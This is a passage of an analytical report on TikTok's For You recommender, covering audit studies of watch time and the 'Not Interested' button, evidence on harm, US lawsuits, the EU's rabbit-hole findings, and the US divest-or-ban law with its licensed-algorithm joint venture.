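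In a separate test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for cloned accounts that kept watching them, 16% for those that skipped them and 4.75% for those that pressed "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the baseline. The accounts that pressed the button had first watched each cooking video, so the button outweighed the watch time. The button evidently works, but users have to find it, and it appears only in the share menu or after a long press on the video.

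The results on topics returning are harder to interpret. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" when the account that had gone back to watching a topic got significantly more videos on it than the account that was still objecting. Users would often want this, since someone who starts watching recipes again probably likes them again. Someone trying to stop gambling would not, and watch time alone can't distinguish the two cases. The test also doesn't show that the recommender kept a record of the old interest. A new account that began watching cooking videos would get more of them too, and the third phase didn't include one for comparison. The lower numbers for betting may reflect how rare betting videos are, because an account that had removed them from its feed had few chances to start watching them again.

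Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge limits on how far their results apply. Their accounts had one interest each and never liked, shared or followed anything. The accounts also objected to every video on the topic, which few people would have the patience to do, and didn't develop a new interest to replace the old one. Many users complain that "Not Interested" doesn't work. Kaplan and colleagues accept that this may match those users' experience, because a statistically clear drop can still leave more videos on a topic than a person can stand.

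### How quickly audits date

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, spent about nine person-months trying to repeat Boeker and Urman's work and a later audit. The published code for one audit was incomplete, and the code for the other had disappeared. TikTok changed its web pages several times during the study and banned 20 of the team's accounts during or after it. When the team ran new accounts in January and February 2025, watching had the strongest effect on the feed, ahead of following. Playing a video four times had a much larger effect than playing it once.

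TikTok may have changed its recommender between 2021 and 2025, but the methods could also explain the difference. Mosnar and colleagues used European privacy law to request their accounts' data from TikTok. The viewing histories were almost complete, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts, as well as for real people who used only the website. The recommender may therefore never have received the likes and follows that the team was comparing with watching. The choice of measure also matters. Accounts in different countries had almost nothing in common under a strict comparison of hashtags, but were around 65% similar under a looser one.

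Even the replication by Mosnar and colleagues makes a doubtful comparison. They conclude that feeds have become much more diverse, based on a drop in similarity between accounts that behaved identically, from 35% to about 10%. But the older figure is the share of posts that two accounts had in common, while the newer one is the average hashtag similarity across pairs of videos, so the numbers could differ this much even if the feed hadn't changed.

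It is therefore unwise to say confidently that one signal matters most, or to treat 93% or 44.5% as a property of TikTok. Each number describes a few accounts over a few weeks. Kaplan and colleagues used the app, where TikTok does record explicit actions, but their audit is also a snapshot. The more modest claim that watching more of something tends to bring more of it has held up.

*Counting How the Seconds Count* combined sessions with 68 real users and donated viewing histories covering 2.65 million videos. Feeds became more individual over time rather than converging on whatever was trending. People spent much of each day's viewing on a few topics, but those topics changed often, and users rated videos more highly when the topics varied. This fits the TikTok engineers' concern about boring people with similar clips, but it offers little reassurance about the minority who keep watching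 the same thing.

### From exposure to harm

In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) trained a program to find, by trial and error, the actions that make TikTok show more of a chosen kind of video. The program got TikTok to serve it twice as much negative mental-health content as a control account. Because it was seeking out these videos, the result is little evidence of how many people reach them by accident. Two Amnesty International studies found that the feed can lead children who engage with videos about mental health to depressive and suicidal content, according to Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*.

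An internal TikTok review that Bloomberg described in August 2026 concerns Chase Nasca, who killed himself in February 2022 at age 16. In his last two weeks he had viewed more than 7,500 videos, over 500 a day. Of these, 73% had themes of sadness or personal struggle and 10% broke TikTok's own rules on normalizing suicide or self-harm, as Reddick (2026) reports in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*. By then TikTok had changed its recommender to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. It withheld the change from a control group of about 10% of its American users, some 15 million people, to measure the effect on engagement, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*. Nasca was in that group, and the review noted that the protections had failed to take effect on him "by design".

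This is strong evidence about exposure and about what TikTok chose to measure, but it can't establish that the videos caused his death. A boy already in despair may watch sad videos for longer, and the recommender will respond by showing him more. The feed could also have deepened his despair, and one person's history can't separate these explanations.

Fourteen US attorneys general sued TikTok in October 2024, and faulty redactions in Kentucky's complaint let Kentucky Public Radio and NPR read hidden passages about the company's own research on compulsive use. According to the complaint, TikTok had found that a user forms a habit after 260 videos, which the state's investigators calculated could take under 35 minutes. The company had also tested a tool that prompts teenagers after an hour of use, and their average time in the app fell from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. A project manager wrote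 that reducing time spent was not the goal. TikTok replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context, and pointed to safeguards such as screen-time limits and parental controls.

The figure of 260 videos is less precise than it sounds. People who enjoy an app watch more of it and come back more often, so the threshold may identify keen users without showing that the videos made them keen. The company's own test of the time-limit tool is more informative. It found a cut of 1.4%, which is close to nothing.

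Randomized experiments can show causation, and two recent studies used them to test the effects of particular videos and of leaving an app. In 2024 Madison Blackburn and Rachel Hogg published an experiment in which 273 young women watched several minutes of TikTok videos that were either neutral or promoted extreme thinness. Satisfaction with their own bodies fell more among the women who saw the videos promoting thinness. So some videos harm at least some viewers, at least briefly. In 2025 Hunt Allcott and colleagues published much larger experiments in which they paid some users to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and others for only one. Emotional well-being improved by 0.06 standard deviations for those who left Facebook and by 0.04 for those who left Instagram. An improvement of 0.06 would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

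With a small average effect, social media may still seriously harm a few people, but it is hard to blame for most unhappiness. Neither experiment tested TikTok's recommender. Testing it would require giving random groups of users different rankings and then asking how they felt. TikTok had already done the first part with its control group, but reportedly to measure engagement.

### American courts

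Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old from Pennsylvania, died in 2021 after attempting the "blackout challenge", a dare to choke oneself until one passes out. Her mother sued TikTok, alleging that it had recommended videos of the challenge in Nylah's For You feed. In 2022 a federal district court dismissed the case under Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. An appeals court reversed the dismissal in August 2024, in *Anderson v. TikTok*. According to Le and colleagues' summary of the ruling, the judges reasoned that TikTok's recommendations are its own "expressive" product, while Section 230 protects a platform only for other people's information. The court suggested that it might have ruled differently if Nylah had found the videos by searching.

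The ruling let the case go ahead without deciding whether TikTok was to blame. It also gave TikTok a possible new defense, because if recommendations are the company's own speech, the First Amendment may protect them. The ruling binds federal courts in only a few states, and in February 2025 another appeals court held that Section 230 did cover Facebook's ranking of posts.

Other plaintiffs have avoided the problem by suing over the app's design instead of particular videos. TikTok has settled two such cases just before trial. The first, in January 2026, was with K.G.M., a young Californian woman who had also sued other platforms. The second, in September, was with Alabama, which had argued that the recommender was addictive and that the company knew it harmed children. TikTok will pay the state at least $100 million, and up to $183.8 million more if enough other states reach similar settlements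 (Huamani, 2026, *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*).

Teenagers in Alabama will get a two-hour daily limit, no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and prompts to pause after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use. They will also be able to opt in to a feed without personalization, which is the only one of these changes that affects the ranking. Experience with the earlier time-limit tool suggests that the prompts will do little, though the overnight block might do more. Because TikTok settled, neither case produced a jury verdict on whether its feed causes harm.

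### The European Commission's case against the For You feed

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks that their design creates and to reduce them effectively. The European Commission, which enforces the act, opened an investigation into TikTok in February 2024 and issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026. The first, in February, concerned addictive design: infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalized recommender. The Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and that its time-management tools were too easy to dismiss (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*,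 2026). In July the Commission turned to minors' accounts and objected to TikTok recommending minors' videos to other users.

The findings of 6 November concern the recommender itself. Officials believe this is the first enforcement action anywhere against a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026). With help from psychologists and psychiatrists, the officials analyzed around 20,000 videos, deliberately choosing ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. The Commission argues that a single "what I eat in a day" clip is harmless but hundreds in a row are not, so removing bad videos can't solve the problem.

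TikTok itself identified part of this risk in its 2025 risk assessment, where it discusses "Concentrated Content" and describes models that spread similar videos out. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) shows that the evidence for this safeguard is weak. TikTok rated the remaining risk as "Medium" partly because of how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the safeguard deals with videos that break no rules, so removals can't show whether it works. TikTok also doesn't disclose in the assessment how much repetition it tolerates.

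The Commission's evidence is hard to check because it keeps its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. It claims, for example, that the "Not Interested" button stops working after a while, but Kaplan and colleagues found that the button worked well for accounts that pressed it every time. Both could be right if real users press it a few times and then give up, but outsiders can't tell whether the Commission observed this.

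The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, make its controls easier to reach and stop relying on viewing time, according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). In the leaked scoring formula, the last demand would mean setting the value of watch time to zero. This would address the concern more directly than any pause or prompt. But if TikTok applied the demand literally, it would also have to ignore skips, which are a form of viewing time. Most people use skips to show the app that they are bored, and in Kaplan and colleagues' test, skipping alone cut cooking videos by almost half.

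TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before the Commission decides. The maximum fine is 6% of ByteDance's worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $11 billion if the company reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025. The Commission also proposed a law in September 2026, the KIDS Act, that would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Because of the word "solely", a platform might comply by adding one survey question to a formula that still relies mostly on watch time.

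## 2024 to 2026: the divest-or-ban law and the licensed algorithm

While European regulators want TikTok to change what its recommender optimizes for, the US Congress tried to change who controls it. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which President Biden signed on 24 April 2024, required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operations or face a US ban. Supporters feared that China could obtain data on about 170 million American users and secretly influence what they watched.

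### How the law works

The law penalizes companies that help distribute, maintain or update TikTok, chiefly app stores and hosting firms, but not people who use it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for each American user. Tan, Reid and Doe (2026) calculate in *Procedural Motions*, a filing in their lawsuit over the law's enforcement, that penalties for 170 million users could reach $850 billion. The ban took effect after 270 days, on 19 January 2025. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but only by certifying to Congress that the parties had made significant progress toward a sale and had signed binding agreements.

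Only a "qualified divestiture" lifts the ban, and the president decides whether a sale qualifies. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel quotes both parts of the test in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026). First, a foreign adversary must no longer control the app. A company counts as controlled if owners from an adversary country together hold at least 20% of it, or if they direct it, however small their stake. Second, the sale must rule out any "operational relationship" between the American business and former affiliates that a foreign adversary controls. Such a relationship includes "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" and any agreement to share data.

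ByteDance could therefore reduce its stake to 19.9% and still fail the second part. China's export controls made this part especially hard to meet, because Beijing could block ByteDance from selling the recommender and the American law appeared to forbid licensing it.

### Project Texas

TikTok had already offered the government an alternative to a sale, called Project Texas. According to Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga*, TikTok would store American data with Oracle and put a dedicated American unit, USDS, in charge of protecting it, with outside oversight. Oracle would also inspect the source code. But ByteDance would still own TikTok, and its engineers in China would keep developing the recommender.

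The government rejected the plan as inadequate. In 2024 a Justice Department official, David Newman, told a court that TikTok had about two billion lines of code and that Oracle expected a review to take three years. Markey (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, cites this estimate in a letter to Adam Presser, the joint venture's president. To finish in three years, reviewers would have to read about 1.8 million lines a day while ByteDance's engineers kept changing the code. Newman also argued that even a complete review couldn't show that TikTok would use a feature only for harmless commercial purposes. For example, a value weight that favors long videos looks the same in the code whatever the motive.

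### The two court rulings

ByteDance, TikTok and several creators challenged the law under the First Amendment. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it on 6 December 2024. The majority assumed that the law had to pass the strictest constitutional test and accepted both of the government's justifications, the risk of data collection and the risk of covert content manipulation. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw. But the judges accepted its prediction that TikTok would try to comply if Beijing asked, and they found it striking that TikTok never squarely denied having complied with such a request before.

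The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, but on narrower grounds. It applied a less demanding test and held that preventing China from collecting Americans' data was enough to justify the law. It concluded Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone, so it did not rule on whether the fear of manipulation could also justify it. In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed the decision to leave that question open, observing that what some people consider covert manipulation others consider editorial discretion.

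The Supreme Court upheld the law as it applied to TikTok without striking out any part, so the clause against cooperating on a recommender stayed in force. A sale that secured Americans' data but left ByteDance involved in the recommender could still break the law, even though it would address the danger the Court relied on.

### A year of extensions

TikTok shut down its American service on the evening of 18 January 2025, and Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. Donald Trump, who was about to return to office, promised an extension, and the service was back the next day. On 20 January he ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. He issued similar orders in April and June, and two more in September. According to Tan, Reid and Doe, none of the five included the certifications the law requires. The Justice Department justified the delays by citing the president's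 powers over national security and foreign affairs. The Center for American Progress' *The TikTok Deal Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* quotes Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, who called this "an astounding assertion of executive power".

A deal was close in April 2025, but China withheld its approval after Trump announced new tariffs. The two governments agreed on a framework in Madrid in mid-September. Wang Jingtao, a senior official at China's internet regulator, said it covered licensing the algorithm and other intellectual property, and entrusting American user data and content security to a partner. With a license, Beijing could approve the deal while ByteDance kept ownership of the recommender.

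On 25 September Trump issued an order finding that the deal would be a qualified divestiture once the parties had signed the agreements. According to the order, a new joint venture would control the algorithm, the code and moderation decisions, and no operational relationship with ByteDance would remain. Vice President JD Vance valued the new company at about $14 billion, according to Stocktwits' *TikTok Stays Alive In US Under New Deal Forged By Trump*. Analysts had valued the American business at $40 billion to $50 billion. A group led by the businessman Frank McCourt had offered $20 billion and planned not to use ByteDance's recommender, which would have avoided the licensing problem. Tan, Reid and Doe allege that the winning investors had enriched the president and that the White House turned McCourt's group away because it had not.

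TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, confirmed the agreements to employees in December. The deal closed on 22 January 2026, a day before the last extension ran out.

### Who runs the American app

The new company is TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC. Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati firm MGX hold 15% each, and ByteDance holds 19.9%, according to PBS's *National security experts argue U.S. TikTok deal falls short*. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors own about 30%, and smaller investors own the rest.

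The joint venture calls itself majority-owned by Americans, which is true only if ByteDance's existing American investors count. ByteDance and MGX hold about 35% of the shares, affiliates of ByteDance's investors hold about 30%, and other owners hold the remaining 35%. The law permits this because it restricts owners from adversary countries, not Americans who also own part of ByteDance. But those investors have little reason to want the two companies fully separated.

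| Part of the American business | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Intellectual property in the recommender | ByteDance, which licenses it to the joint venture |
| Retraining, testing and updating the recommender | Joint venture |
| American users' data | Joint venture, in Oracle's cloud |
| Moderation | Joint venture |
| Advertising, e-commerce and marketing | ByteDance's American subsidiaries |
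| Making the app work with TikTok abroad | ByteDance's American subsidiaries |

Gordon (2026) points out in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* that this closely resembles ByteDance's earlier plan. Oracle again hosts the data and checks the code, and the name USDS comes from Project Texas. The main changes are that outside investors now own most of the company responsible for the data, its board is majority-American, and it has promised to retrain the recommender. Chew, who still runs TikTok for ByteDance in the rest of the world, sits on that board.

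### Whether a license satisfies the law

In July 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel defended the new arrangement in an opinion for the White House, which had asked whether employees could now install TikTok on federal government devices, where a 2022 law had banned it. The ban covers TikTok and any successor that ByteDance, or an entity it owns, develops or provides. The office reasoned that the joint venture provides the app, and that ByteDance no longer develops it because the joint venture is revising the app's most important component, the recommender. It also argued that owning a company means controlling it, since nobody would say that an investor with some Meta shares owns Meta. The 20% threshold in the 2024 law supports this reading.

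Most of the opinion's facts about the joint venture come from a 6 March letter by its general counsel, AnnaLou Tirol. The opinion acknowledges that different facts could call its reading into question, but it doesn't test Tirol's account. It assumes that a qualified divestiture took place and never discusses the license. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt, in *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026), objects that ByteDance plainly still owns part of the company and that users never had to switch to a new app. The White House lifted the device ban anyway, The Straits Times reported on 11 August in *TikTok ban lifted from US government devices* (2026), though individual agencies can still keep TikTok off their devices.

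Whether the license counts as cooperation on a recommender depends partly on its terms. If ByteDance handed over the code once and the joint venture has maintained it alone since, the two companies might not need to cooperate further. If ByteDance keeps sending updates, it is hard to call the arrangement anything but cooperation. Markey asked Presser which of these the license provides for, and requested a copy of the license and a reply by 18 June.

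Markey also doubted that checking updates would provide much protection, because ByteDance could hide a malicious change in an urgent security patch. The joint venture would then have to choose between installing the patch quickly and reviewing it properly. Markey had opposed the 2024 law because he believed full compliance would force TikTok to shut down in the United States, but he argued that the deal ignored the law's central aim.

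Tan, Reid and Doe claim to know more about how the companies work together. Doe, a former employee suing under a pseudonym, alleges that the joint venture has too few engineers to run the app and relies on ByteDance's staff and internal software. The joint venture's data scientists allegedly write queries with help from ByteDance employees, some in China, and often send those employees the results. According to Tirol's letter, ByteDance's staff may not directly access or retrieve data from the protected American system. Both accounts could be accurate, because a rule against direct access doesn't prevent someone inside the system from passing on aggregated results.

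No court has tested these allegations. Doe lost a job in the reorganization and holds ByteDance stock. But TikTok gave the allegations some support in 2024, when it told the D.C. Circuit that a new team of engineers would need years to learn the source code well enough to maintain it. TikTok was arguing that a forced sale was impossible, so it had reason to exaggerate. Even so, to be independent by January 2026, the joint venture would have had to assemble a team that could maintain the code very quickly.

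The petitioners also argue, less convincingly, that a ByteDance subsidiary still publishes the American app, and that it has the same identification number in Apple's store as the app in many other countries. But the recommender runs on servers, not on the phone, and Lin's tests of TikTok and Douyin showed that servers can make apps with the same code behave differently. The shared app shows that the companies still cooperate on software, but not who controls the ranking.

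On the public evidence, the deal is difficult to reconcile with the second part of the law's test. Even if the license was a one-time transfer, ByteDance's subsidiaries still run advertising and e-commerce inside the American app, which is an operational relationship in the ordinary sense. The government's best argument is that Congress let the president decide whether a deal meets the test, and he decided that this one does.

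### What retraining can and cannot change

Retraining on Americans' behavior would change many of the recommender's predictions. It could also remove manipulation hidden in the learned numbers, for example if someone had trained the old model on doctored data. Removal would be most reliable if the joint venture started from scratch, because traces of the old training may remain if it only adjusts ByteDance's numbers. Markey asked whether retraining would cover the entire core system or only parts of it.

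A bias written into the code or the value weights would remain after either kind of retraining. Suppose a hidden rule halves the score of every video about Tibet. The old model gives one of these videos 2.0 points, and the rule reduces that to 1.0. The retrained model learns that Americans like the video and gives it 2.4 points, which the rule reduces to 1.2. The video still ranks below one that scores 1.5. A filter that removed videos about Tibet before ranking would have an even larger effect, because the retrained model would never score them.

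The data can also preserve the effects of an old bias. People can't react to videos they never saw, so a model trained on data from a biased feed has fewer examples from the videos the feed hid. A system like Monolith may have no embeddings for those videos at all. The joint venture could reduce this problem by showing some videos at random and training on the reactions, but that would make the feed worse for a while.

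To rule out manipulation, the joint venture would have to control the value weights, filters and moderation labels as well as the training data. Trump's September order gives it control of all of these, at least on paper. Tech Policy Press' *US Power Play Over TikTok Did Nothing to Protect Americans* argues that Oracle can audit the algorithm but can't change it alone or block updates that come from ByteDance's intellectual property. This seriously limits Oracle, but Oracle is only one of the owners, and the joint venture may have powers that Oracle lacks. Publishing the license would settle much of the question of what the joint venture can control.

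### Complaints about the new owners

Within days of the closing, users accused the new owners of censorship. Some found no results when they searched for "Epstein", the surname of the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, who had known Trump. Others posted screenshots in which TikTok called the search a violation of its community guidelines, according to *Has US-Owned TikTok Become a Tool of the Trump Agenda?*. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced an investigation into whether TikTok was suppressing criticism of Trump. TikTok blamed a power outage at a data center, which it said had caused slow loading and display errors.

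An outage fits many of the complaints. Some people's feeds filled with videos in Russian, and some new videos appeared to have no viewers, neither of which would help Trump. An outage explains the guideline message less well, because a broken server would more likely return an error or an empty page. A faulty safety filter or a deliberate block could produce such a message. Screenshots that users chose to post can't distinguish between these explanations, but comparing searches for political and harmless terms during the same hours would have helped.

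The owners' ties to Trump make the suspicion understandable. Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison had hosted a fundraiser for Trump, and Jeff Yass, founder of the investment firm Susquehanna, had given $16 million to a pro-Trump political committee. Affiliates of Susquehanna also own part of the joint venture. The 2024 law offers no remedy if American owners favor an American president, because it covers only control by foreign adversaries. The First Amendment may protect such favoritism as editorial judgment, unless the government demanded it.

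### The lawsuit over the deal

Zhaocheng Anthony Tan and Garrett Reid, two Californian software engineers who own shares in Google's and Instagram's parent companies, filed *Tan v. Trump* on 5 March 2026. They are asking the D.C. Circuit to declare both the extensions and the approval of the deal unlawful, and to order the attorney general to investigate violations. Doe joined in April.

The government's main arguments for dismissal are that the petitioners missed a 90-day deadline and that they lack standing, meaning they have not suffered the kind of injury needed to sue, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*. Neither argument concerns the recommender. The petitioners filed 161 days after Trump's September order but only 42 days after the closing, so whether they were late depends on which event the court treats as the decision. On standing,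 shareholders usually can't sue over harm to a company they have invested in, and a fall in Alphabet's share price on the day of an announcement could have many causes. Reid also uses TikTok and fears that ByteDance can see his data, which is closer to the harm that the law was meant to prevent.

On 20 July the court left the motion to dismiss to the judges who will hear the full case. It had not decided the case by mid-November. If the petitioners lose on timing or standing, the court may never decide whether a licensed recommender meets the law's test.

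### Germany and Austria

Some European politicians want to copy the American deal. On 18 November 2026 Wolfram Weimer, Germany's minister of state for culture, and Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digital affairs, called for European ownership of TikTok's European business. In Vienna on 26 November they invited TikTok to negotiate a joint venture in which Europeans would hold at least 51%, according to 观察者网's *效仿美国，德奥盯上TikTok欧洲业务* (2026). The News International's *TikTok ownership debate grows as Germany, Austria push EU control* (2026) reports that they want Europeans to be responsible for the recommender and access to data, and argue that regulation alone can't address their concerns about either. TikTok dismissed the idea as meritless. As of late November it was a proposal by two governments, not EU policy. Pröll planned to seek support from other countries' telecommunications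 ministers on 2 December.

The 51% requirement could let ByteDance keep up to 49%, far more than the American law allows. The demand for control of the recommender would be harder to meet, because ByteDance would again need China's permission to transfer the technology. European ownership also wouldn't resolve the European Commission's case against the For You feed. A European company that earns money from advertising would have much the same reasons as ByteDance to give points for watch time.
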